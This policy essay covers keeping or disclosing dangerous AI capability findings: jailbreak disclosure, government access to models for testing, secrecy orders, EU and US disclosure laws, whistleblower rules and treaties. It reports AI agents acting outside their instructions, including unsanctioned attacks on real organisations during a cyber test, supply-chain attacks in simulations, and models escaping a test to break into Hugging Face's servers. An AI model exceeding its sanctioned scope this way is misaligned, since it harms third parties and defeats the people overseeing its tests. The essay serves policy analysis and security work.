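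People would first have to agree on what to report. The experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues widely considered the existing definitions too vague. If the definition is too broad, companies may overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid blame, and if it is too narrow, they may keep a serious finding to themselves.

The proposal is designed mainly for one country. A British evaluator might not want to send a foreign government a method useful for spying, and a waterworks in Kenya would depend on American officials to decide that it counted as a defender. O'Brien and colleagues describe their structure as a minimum that leaves room for other channels. Much of the disclosure across borders would have to go through those channels.

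### Reporting a jailbreak

Jailbreaks are closer to software flaws, because a developer can often block a specific technique after learning of it. Yet researchers may have nowhere to report a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe developers that exclude jailbreaks from their reporting schemes, and others that accept them only under broad non-disclosure agreements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

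OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. But their non-disclosure agreements can keep a researcher silent even after the developer has fixed the problem, and may stop her from telling a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer scheme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable requires no such agreement and lets people warn other affected developers.

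Researchers usually decide when to publish a flaw, as Project Zero does, and the software maker has to hurry to fix it. Under a bounty agreement, the developer decides, and a researcher who threatens to publish risks a lawsuit and loses the reward.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks and tell every affected developer and relevant government at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited embargo. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that academics released in July 2026, already sends submissions to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to take part.

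A clearinghouse would face the same problem that Microsoft has with its Chinese partners. Suppose a jailbreak works on an American model and a Chinese one. If the clearinghouse tells both developers, the Chinese government may learn the technique before the American company has blocked it. If it tells only the American company, users and possible victims of the Chinese model remain exposed. It could send the Chinese developer a general description first and the exact prompts later, as Microsoft now does, but that would slow the repair.

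### When there is nothing to patch

Google doubts that disclosure schemes suit jailbreaks, because it thinks repairs need long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are probably right about many jailbreak techniques when the model runs on the developer's own servers, and the new filter on Fable took less than three weeks. But the developer of an open-weight model can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded.

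A dangerous AI capability is even harder to fix, because patching the pump software leaves the model able to find other vulnerabilities. The developer could train the ability away or restrict the model, but defenders would then lose a useful tool.

| Finding | Who can respond | What could end the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Hole in the pump software | The maker, then the waterworks | A patch that most waterworks have installed |
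| Jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers | The developer | A filter that blocks it |
| Jailbreak of a downloaded model | Nobody can recall the copies | A fixed date |
| Model's ability to find such holes | Developers and many software makers, each only in part | A fixed date, or the public release of a comparable model |

This also weakens the threat of publication that makes coordinated disclosure work. A 90-day deadline pushes the pump maker to write a patch. A deadline for a capability finding might usefully push the developer to add safeguards before a release. But once several developers have models with the same capability, no one facing the threat can remove the danger.

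Software flaws can be hard to fix too. Spectre came from the way processors were designed, so companies couldn't patch it out of existing chips. They made attacks harder, accepted that some computers would run more slowly, and disclosed the flaw. Evaluators could likewise publish a capability finding once a few specific defences are in place, without waiting for a complete fix. In biology, the Paraphrase Project waited for better screening software, even though AI tools would still be able to redesign toxins.

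Waiting until defenders are ready requires a short list of defenders who can say when they are. The waterworks researcher has such a list for the pump flaw. For the finding that a model can search any industrial software for flaws, the list includes thousands of companies in dozens of countries, and some will never reply. Under its policy for a weakness that affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the necessary information and support before publication. But if the researcher waited until every company was ready, she might never publish. She would do better to set a date, warn as many companies as she can before it, and withhold the prompts if they would still help an attacker.

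## Controlling who may test a model

The waterworks researcher didn't need the developer's permission to test the model because anyone can buy it. Before its release, she would have needed permission, and a refusal would have left her with no finding to publish. Foreign government testers also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Refusing outsiders access to a model works like an embargo on findings that nobody has made yet. It also avoids the problem of enforcing an order abroad, because the developer is usually on the home government's territory. In the earlier formula for secrecy, refusing access keeps the number of holders small and makes rediscovery unlikely, since outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't use. If ten people hold a finding and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it before the model's release, the finding has about a 90 percent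 chance of staying secret until then. After release, outsiders can repeat the experiment.

### What testers agree to

A private evaluator often has to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it receives a model. The agreement can make the test results confidential, among other information, and require the developer's approval before the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that breaks the agreement may be sued and will probably lose access to the developer's next model. Losing access may be the worse threat for a small firm that depends on testing for its income, and the developer can withdraw access wherever the firm is based.

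METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under such an agreement. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information, and that no other report on its website had needed this approval. A review can catch a hazardous detail that the evaluator missed, but it also lets the developer soften an embarrassing conclusion, and readers can't tell which changes the developer asked for.

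Developers can also limit what a tester learns, often by letting them query the model but not inspect its internals. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries protect secrets from auditors, with accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms with escorts. These measures are useful across borders because they don't need a court to enforce them.

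Restricting testers' access can make a test worse. A tester who has only a few days and can only query the model may miss a dangerous capability. Tight restrictions can therefore keep even the developer from learning about the capability before release, and a patient attacker may discover it afterward.

### Voluntary agreements and requests

Government institutes mostly rely on voluntary agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Changing that would take legislation. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that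 those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

For a while the two governments shared access to models. They signed a testing partnership in April 2024. AISI lists two joint pre-release evaluations from later that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

A government can also ask a developer to keep a model from foreign testers. The developer may refuse, but that is risky if it needs the government's goodwill. By September 2026 Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, since the export letter in June had led it to take two models offline. A request is hard to challenge because it may leave no formal order for a court to review.

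### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three parts that affect findings:

- **Classified benchmarking.** Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order contains no plan for telling the public.
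- **A voluntary window.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The terms include non-disclosure requirements, and the government helps choose the partners.
- **A clearinghouse.** The Treasury and other agencies must work with companies to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. This could help with the hole in the pump software, but it isn't designed for the finding that a model can discover such holes.

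The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing them. That disclaimer doesn't address whether testers may publish their findings.

Under the voluntary window, the US government sees a model before the trusted partners do, but the order doesn't mention foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners, so AISI may not be one. The detailed framework might settle this, but Semafor reported in August that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't plan to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

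### The halt to American reports

The week after Trump signed the order, unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. According to the story, carried by Hindustan Times, officials had already made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to test models internally. In the statement quoted in the story, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

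The sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and some saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross wanted more say. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong. If the sources are right, the silence may be due to rivalry between officials as well as any fear that the reports would help attackers.

The order's last fixed deadline passed on 1 August, but the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* appeared on 8 November. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

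At least one result involving CAISI became public after the halt. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Perhaps the instruction covered only CAISI's own reports, or perhaps officials were willing to publish a result that favoured American companies.

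### Britain's access

AISI continued to publish findings about American models. On 4 August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counted 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said two involved its model. AISI had told the agents to attack a simulated network and declared several systems out of scope, but had also given them live internet access. It had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. AISI said the behaviour deserved attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new".

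AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September. But on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given access to anyone outside the United States. Anthropic didn't explain the decision when ITPro asked. Unnamed British officials quoted in the *Financial Times* saw a "wider protectionist shift".

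Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Two days later, Politico reported, again from unnamed sources, that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, an unnamed senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy still allowed some foreign testing before release, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, possibly after American agencies had done so.

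On 28 September AISI still published a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. The reported request concerned access to new models, and AISI already had this result.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary saying that representatives for Trump and the two companies hadn't immediately responded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the interval between the Politico and *Telegraph* stories, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter.

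Later that month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about the current arrangements but said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

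### The December report

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network that AISI built, called Zero Energy. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. To succeed, they had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research division.

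GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that either model could break into any well-defended company.

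OpenAI said AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* from TRT Haber. The findings came out about two weeks after the model went on sale, and Britain's prime minister had seen them the day before. So access to the unreleased model gave the British government private notice of findings that the public saw only after release.

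### What the American silence withheld

The 2026 events are an imperfect test of whether one country can embargo a finding, because nobody reported that Washington asked AISI to suppress a result AISI already had. The unpublished work of CAISI, the American centre, also cannot be compared with AISI's. Still, AISI's reports show what the public could learn while CAISI was silent.

| Model | AISI's access before release | AISI's separate reports by 1 December |
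|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Supply-chain attacks in September, Zero Energy in December |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | None on its blog by late November |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Reportedly withheld | None on its blog by late November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, according to OpenAI | Zero Energy in December |

The table suggests that refusing access can prevent a report, but the evidence is weak because AISI doesn't publish a separate report on every model it tests. For example, it was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October, and its blog had no separate report on that model by late November either.

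CAISI's silence did much less to keep other findings about Astra secret, because OpenAI and the private tester Irregular published their own results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges in one test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest class.

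AISI added a government's evidence on two questions that such scores don't settle: how often Astra attacked systems outside its instructions, and whether it could get through a hardened network with no planted route. A company could have published similar results, but readers would have had more reason to suspect that it had chosen a flattering test.

Refusing access also has a drawback for the country that does it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. A developer that denies AISI access may therefore release a model with vulnerabilities that AISI would have found.

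### Where control over access ends

Once a model is on general sale, foreign testers can use it like any other customer. They see less than invited testers, because safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may stop them from running enough tests. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A developer can therefore still restrict some findings after release, though a tester with a good jailbreak may get around this. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic can keep choosing its testers for as long as it likes.

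Developers lose control over who may test a model when they publish its weights, because testers can then train its safeguards away without permission. AISI found in July that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this result didn't predict whether open models would match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

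Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assumes that open models lag by four to six months, and expects them to match the cyber capabilities of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. Astra went on sale in mid-November, so open models would catch up between mid-March and mid-May. Anyone with suitable hardware could then look for the capabilities that AISI found. The executive order's 30-day window gives defenders a useful head start, but they need much longer to replace old systems.

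The US government also has little influence over developers elsewhere. Semafor reported that, according to people familiar with the plan who spoke to Politico, the US vetting would cover only top-tier models from US developers. The United States can't control whether Moonshot shows its next model to AISI. China could try to stop Moonshot from doing so, but that would achieve little if the company then published the weights.

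### Security and scrutiny

The best security argument for secrecy is that developers could train models to do well or badly on benchmark tasks if agencies published them. Publishing the exact threshold for a covered model might also help a developer stay just below it. These are good reasons to keep the tasks and scoring rules confidential, but they don't justify hiding every result.

Semafor made a broader case for secrecy. Early access lets the government learn what new models can do before others do, which could help its own cyber operations as well as its defence, so it would naturally want to keep that knowledge to itself. Semafor also doubted that the secret framework contained much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

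Giving more testers access also creates more chances for tests to go wrong. The incident AISI disclosed in August began when it decided to run models on the live internet, at least one of them with its cyber classifiers switched off. AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and in October it acknowledged that work remained. Governments should limit such tests to institutes that can contain them. But secrecy at home also has risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers.

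Critics worry mainly that officials could use secrecy to protect companies or themselves. Some told AP that findings could be altered or toned down to please the industry. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that officials should explain such important decisions in public. AP compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash vehicles and publish the results. Semafor noted a similar objection, that nobody approves new medicines using secret methods.

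The halt also leaves the public more dependent on the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests run by developers or by outside testers they select. AISI's reports are an exception because a government institute publishes them, but AISI also depends on developers for access. The American centre might have been a stronger check if it had kept publishing, though it is small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to AP. Some people told AP that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

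The December report shows how publication can help defenders. In a companion post, Haigh warned that the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks on their own. He told organisations to patch flaws within hours and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He admitted that none of this advice was new. But a published test gives a small company a reason to act on it now. A classified briefing might have reached ministers and power companies, but would probably have missed most small firms.

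Attackers could read the report too, and learn that GPT-6.2 Astra is worth stealing or jailbreaking. But Irregular's scores also showed a sharp increase in cyber capability for GPT-6 Astra, so the extra risk from AISI's headline result was probably small. A full transcript of the attacks would be more dangerous, because someone could try the same techniques on a real network without the model.

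## Laws that require disclosure

Some governments require AI developers to disclose what their own tests found, even if they give outside testers no access to the model. A developer may have to publish the information or report it to a regulator, whose staff must keep it confidential. Publication ends an embargo on whatever it reveals. If the developer reports a finding confidentially, the embargo continues, but more people could leak the finding. Those people may also be able to act on it while it is still secret.

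### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to threaten public health, safety or security on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. They must also keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request.

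A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting describe the Code there as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market, though the office can allow a short delay if it gets an interim version. According to A&O Shearman, a law firm, the report covers the model's risks, the measures against them, the reasons for releasing it and any external evaluation. Signatories may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They publish only a summary for the public, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out anything that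 would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If someone uses a model to shut down a waterworks, for example, the developer may have two days to report it. A test result isn't normally an incident, so these deadlines don't apply when a model finds a security hole in pump software during an evaluation. Most capability findings therefore reach the AI Office through Model Reports and requests for documentation.

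Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. EU institutions must also refuse public requests for documents if releasing them would undermine public security.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. This comes close to a legal duty to publish capability findings, but the summary needn't include prompts or transcripts.

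The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer can therefore withhold a dangerous method, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as claiming that the model is safe when it knows otherwise.

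Other reports under SB 53 go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries can cover models that no outsider has seen. The developers also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. California exempts these reports from its public records law.

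New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including on redaction, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers covered by Illinois's SB 315 have to check that measure separately, because one state's acceptance of a redaction doesn't bind another.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | When | What the developer may withhold |
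|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office | On request | No general right to redact |
| EU Model Report, under the Code | AI Office | By the model's release | What national security laws binding the developer require |
| EU summary, under the Code | Public, if needed to assess or reduce risk | No fixed deadline | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
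| EU serious incident, under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | No general right to redact |
| California risk summary | Public | By the model's release | Trade secrets; security and safety details; what other laws protect |
| California critical incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No general right to redact |
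| New York critical incident | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No general right to redact |

Congress may add a national law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws.

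Several of these duties overlap, so a company can meet them with much the same paperwork. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a single safety policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. The laws differ more over secrecy. California expressly lets a developer withhold information from the public to protect American national security, but the EU gives the developer much less freedom to withhold the same information from the AI Office.

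### When Washington and Brussels disagree

Suppose an American developer is about to sell a model in Europe when its tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. A US official asks the developer not to tell anyone abroad. But the developer has signed the Code, so it has committed to including the result in its Model Report, and the AI Office has also requested the technical documentation.

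Only the European duty to hand over documentation is legally binding, because it comes from the Act rather than the voluntary Code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

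The US government's request has no comparable force, because the American framework for reviewing models before release, set up under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. A developer may have accepted non-disclosure terms to take part, but that promise doesn't usually excuse it from another government's law.

The AI Act's national security exception doesn't cover a model on general sale just because another country considers a test result sensitive. Article 2(3) preserves EU member states' power over their own national security and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Code allows redactions only where national security laws require them, so a request to withhold a finding isn't enough.

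The conflict is much harder to resolve if the US government invokes a law. NIST (2026) announced in May that its testing agreements with developers support work in classified settings. If the result came from a classified government test, sending it to the AI Office could be a crime. Commerce might also send an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export an unpublished elicitation method, and the AI Office would count as a foreign recipient. The developer could then redact its Model Report under the Code. But the Act has no clear exception for foreign secrecy laws, so the AI Office could still demand the information.

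The developer has several ways to reduce the conflict:

- It can ask Washington for permission to report the result in confidence, since the AI Office would not be free to publish it.
- If Washington refuses, the developer can ask for a written legal order. An order would give it a better excuse in Brussels and something to challenge in an American court.
- It can report the result and the level of risk straight away, and apply for a licence to send the method.
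- It can delay the European release. The AI Act covers only models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models still in research or development before then.

The third option is probably best if the method is the sensitive part, because the AI Office can judge whether the release is acceptable without knowing every prompt. Delaying the release protects the secret but gives up European sales and leaves European officials unaware of a model that someone elsewhere could use against European networks.

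The developer may follow the American request even though only the European duty binds it. In June, a Commerce Department letter led to two Anthropic models being taken offline within hours. A European fine would take much longer, and the developer could appeal it.

### Employees who report a danger

An embargo on a developer's finding usually depends on the developer's employees honoring the confidentiality agreements they have signed. Whistleblower laws limit these agreements, so a company that enforces the embargo by suing or dismissing an employee for a protected report may be breaking the law.

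The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and some others who report a breach inside the company or to an authority. They can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. An employment contract can't waive these rights. But the directive doesn't affect national rules that protect classified information.

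The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the existing protections had gaps, and recommended a dedicated channel for AI reports. The AI Office opened an anonymous one in November 2025. An employee could use it to report that a company had left a dangerous result out of its Model Report. If the company had disclosed the result to the AI Office and withheld it only from the public, there would probably be no breach to report.

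SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A developer may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or foreign regulators. In the Washington example, SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee in San Francisco who told the AI Office about the missing result, but a colleague in Paris who sent the same message could rely on the EU directive.

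The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't clearly protect someone who reports a dangerous finding that involves no suspected violation.

American government testers, like other federal employees, can disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids the disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. His agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held that a regulation wasn't enough. The 2026 instruction that stopped CAISI's reports had less legal force than a regulation, so a tester who revealed an unclassified danger might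 be protected from dismissal, though she would have to be confident that a court would agree.

Under most of these rules, reports go first to an authority, so the rules interfere less with an embargo than they may seem to. They interfere more when that authority imposed the embargo, because an employee who thinks officials are hiding a danger gains little by reporting it to them and has a stronger reason to go to the press.

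### The Protect Democracy suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) also lets anyone, including foreigners, request an American agency's records, which the agency must release unless an exemption applies. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, the names of its participants and its legal authority. The National Cyber Director's office answered that it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

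Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the rules of the programme but not for classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that companies left out of the framework can't know why, and that Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen. It contrasts the government's secrecy with the disclosures that followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and another outside group published their own analysis.

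The first records arrived by mid-September. Marcus (2026) describes 132 pages with almost everything redacted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He learned very little except that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

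- A seven-page framework dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government listed as the record on legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners they could give a model to before its release.

The index is more informative than the redacted pages. Its dates show that officials were clearing partners for early access over a month before they finished the framework. It lists no separate legal opinion or statute supporting the programme, although such a document could exist outside the scope of the narrowed request.

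The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, but in August an unnamed White House official had reportedly described it as unclassified. Both may be true, because officials can classify a document after someone requests it if they follow a special procedure. The government still has to justify the exemption, and the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, requires "reasonably specific detail" when an agency relies on written statements to withhold records. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

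Hiding the partners' names seems reasonable, because an attacker could target the partners to reach an unreleased model. The government also says the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. It is harder to see why every line of a seven-page framework would help an attacker. The procedures for choosing partners or appealing a decision could probably be public even if the names were not.

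The suit concerns the rules for testing, but similar exemptions could cover CAISI's unpublished findings. FOIA is therefore a weak remedy for a government embargo. Officials can be forced to list what they are withholding and give their reasons, but a court may take months to check those reasons, and by then the model may be out of date.

### Can redaction reconcile the two?

When a law requires a developer to disclose a dangerous capability, each regulator adds readers, some of them abroad, and a public summary can reveal that the capability exists. Someone could argue that this makes secrecy impossible. The usual reply is that the developer can report the finding in confidence and publish a redacted version.

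The reply works well for methods. If ten employees know a method and each person who knows it has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, letting five people at each of three regulators read it raises the chance of a leak from 10 to 22 percent. Regulators can reduce this added risk by asking for the method only when they need it, but they also have to limit who reads it. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If all of them could read the method as well as the ten employees, the chance of a leak would be 67 percent.

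Redaction works less well when merely knowing that a finding exists is dangerous, because a visible gap can reveal that it does. SB 53 lets a developer describe the redaction vaguely if a fuller description would cause harm, but the gap remains visible. A developer that wants complete secrecy may have to postpone the model's release, which is reasonable if the capability is that dangerous.

Confidential reporting can't help if one government forbids a developer to share a finding with another government. Redacting the public version doesn't solve that problem, because the first government wants to keep the finding from the foreign regulator itself. The governments would have to agree on what their regulators may share.

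These laws change very little for independent researchers. The waterworks researcher isn't a developer, so none of the reporting duties applies to her. She can keep her finding secret for 90 days, or permanently, without telling any regulator.

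## Agreements between states

The conflict between Washington and Brussels arose because the two governments had never agreed what to do with a dangerous finding. Country A has a similar problem with the waterworks paper, since it can't silence the co-author in country B unless B helps. Governments could agree in advance which findings to keep secret, whom to tell and when to publish. They have no public agreement of this kind for AI capability findings, but older agreements on patents and exports contain parts of one, as do newer arrangements for AI.

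| Form | Who belongs | What members must do | How a breach comes to light | What follows | What outsiders can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual secrecy orders | NATO states | Keep an ally's secret patent application secret | The invention appears in public | Penalties for individuals under national law | Anything |
| Common control lists | Mostly Western exporting states | Require licences for listed items | Members compare licensing decisions | Complaints from other members | Anything; authors in member states can usually publish openly too |
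| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing binding on secrecy | No system for this | Probably less sharing in future | Anything |
| Incident channel | The United States and China | Alert each other to serious incidents, on terms not yet public | The other side hears of the incident elsewhere | Nothing specified | Anything; neither member has promised silence |
| Treaty with review before publication | States that join | Check papers and hold back restricted ones | Inspectors, whistleblowers, searches of published work | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions | Anything, though members may press them to stop |

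### Keeping an ally's patent secrets

In September 1960, 14 NATO governments agreed to protect each other's secret patent applications. According to the preamble to NATO's *Agreement for the Mutual Safeguarding of Secrecy of Inventions relating to Defence* (1962), a government that made an invention secret usually also forbade the inventor to apply for a patent abroad. As a result, the inventor lost protection there, and allies might not hear about inventions that would help them.

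Suppose Britain imposes secrecy on an engineer's radar design but allows her to file for a patent in Norway. Once she shows the Norwegian authorities the British order and the permission to file, Norway must keep the application secret too, even if it thinks the design is harmless. Norway may first require her to give up any claim to compensation for losses caused by the secrecy. Only Britain can end the arrangement. It must give the other governments six weeks' notice and consider their objections, but they can't overrule it.

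Under a similar agreement for AI findings, country A could let the waterworks researcher send her method to her co-author on condition that country B placed him under the same embargo. If he published anyway, he would be breaking B's law, and B's police and courts could act against him. A wouldn't need to extradite him or persuade a foreign judge to enforce its order.

The NATO agreement also makes it hard for a state to collect secrets and then leave, because a member has to give a year's notice and keeps the obligations it has already taken on. But the agreement provides no inspectors and no penalty for a government that fails to protect an ally's secret. Individuals face criminal liability in every NATO country, according to Managing IP's *Patent secrecy laws and defence inventions across NATO member states*, though national rules differ widely.

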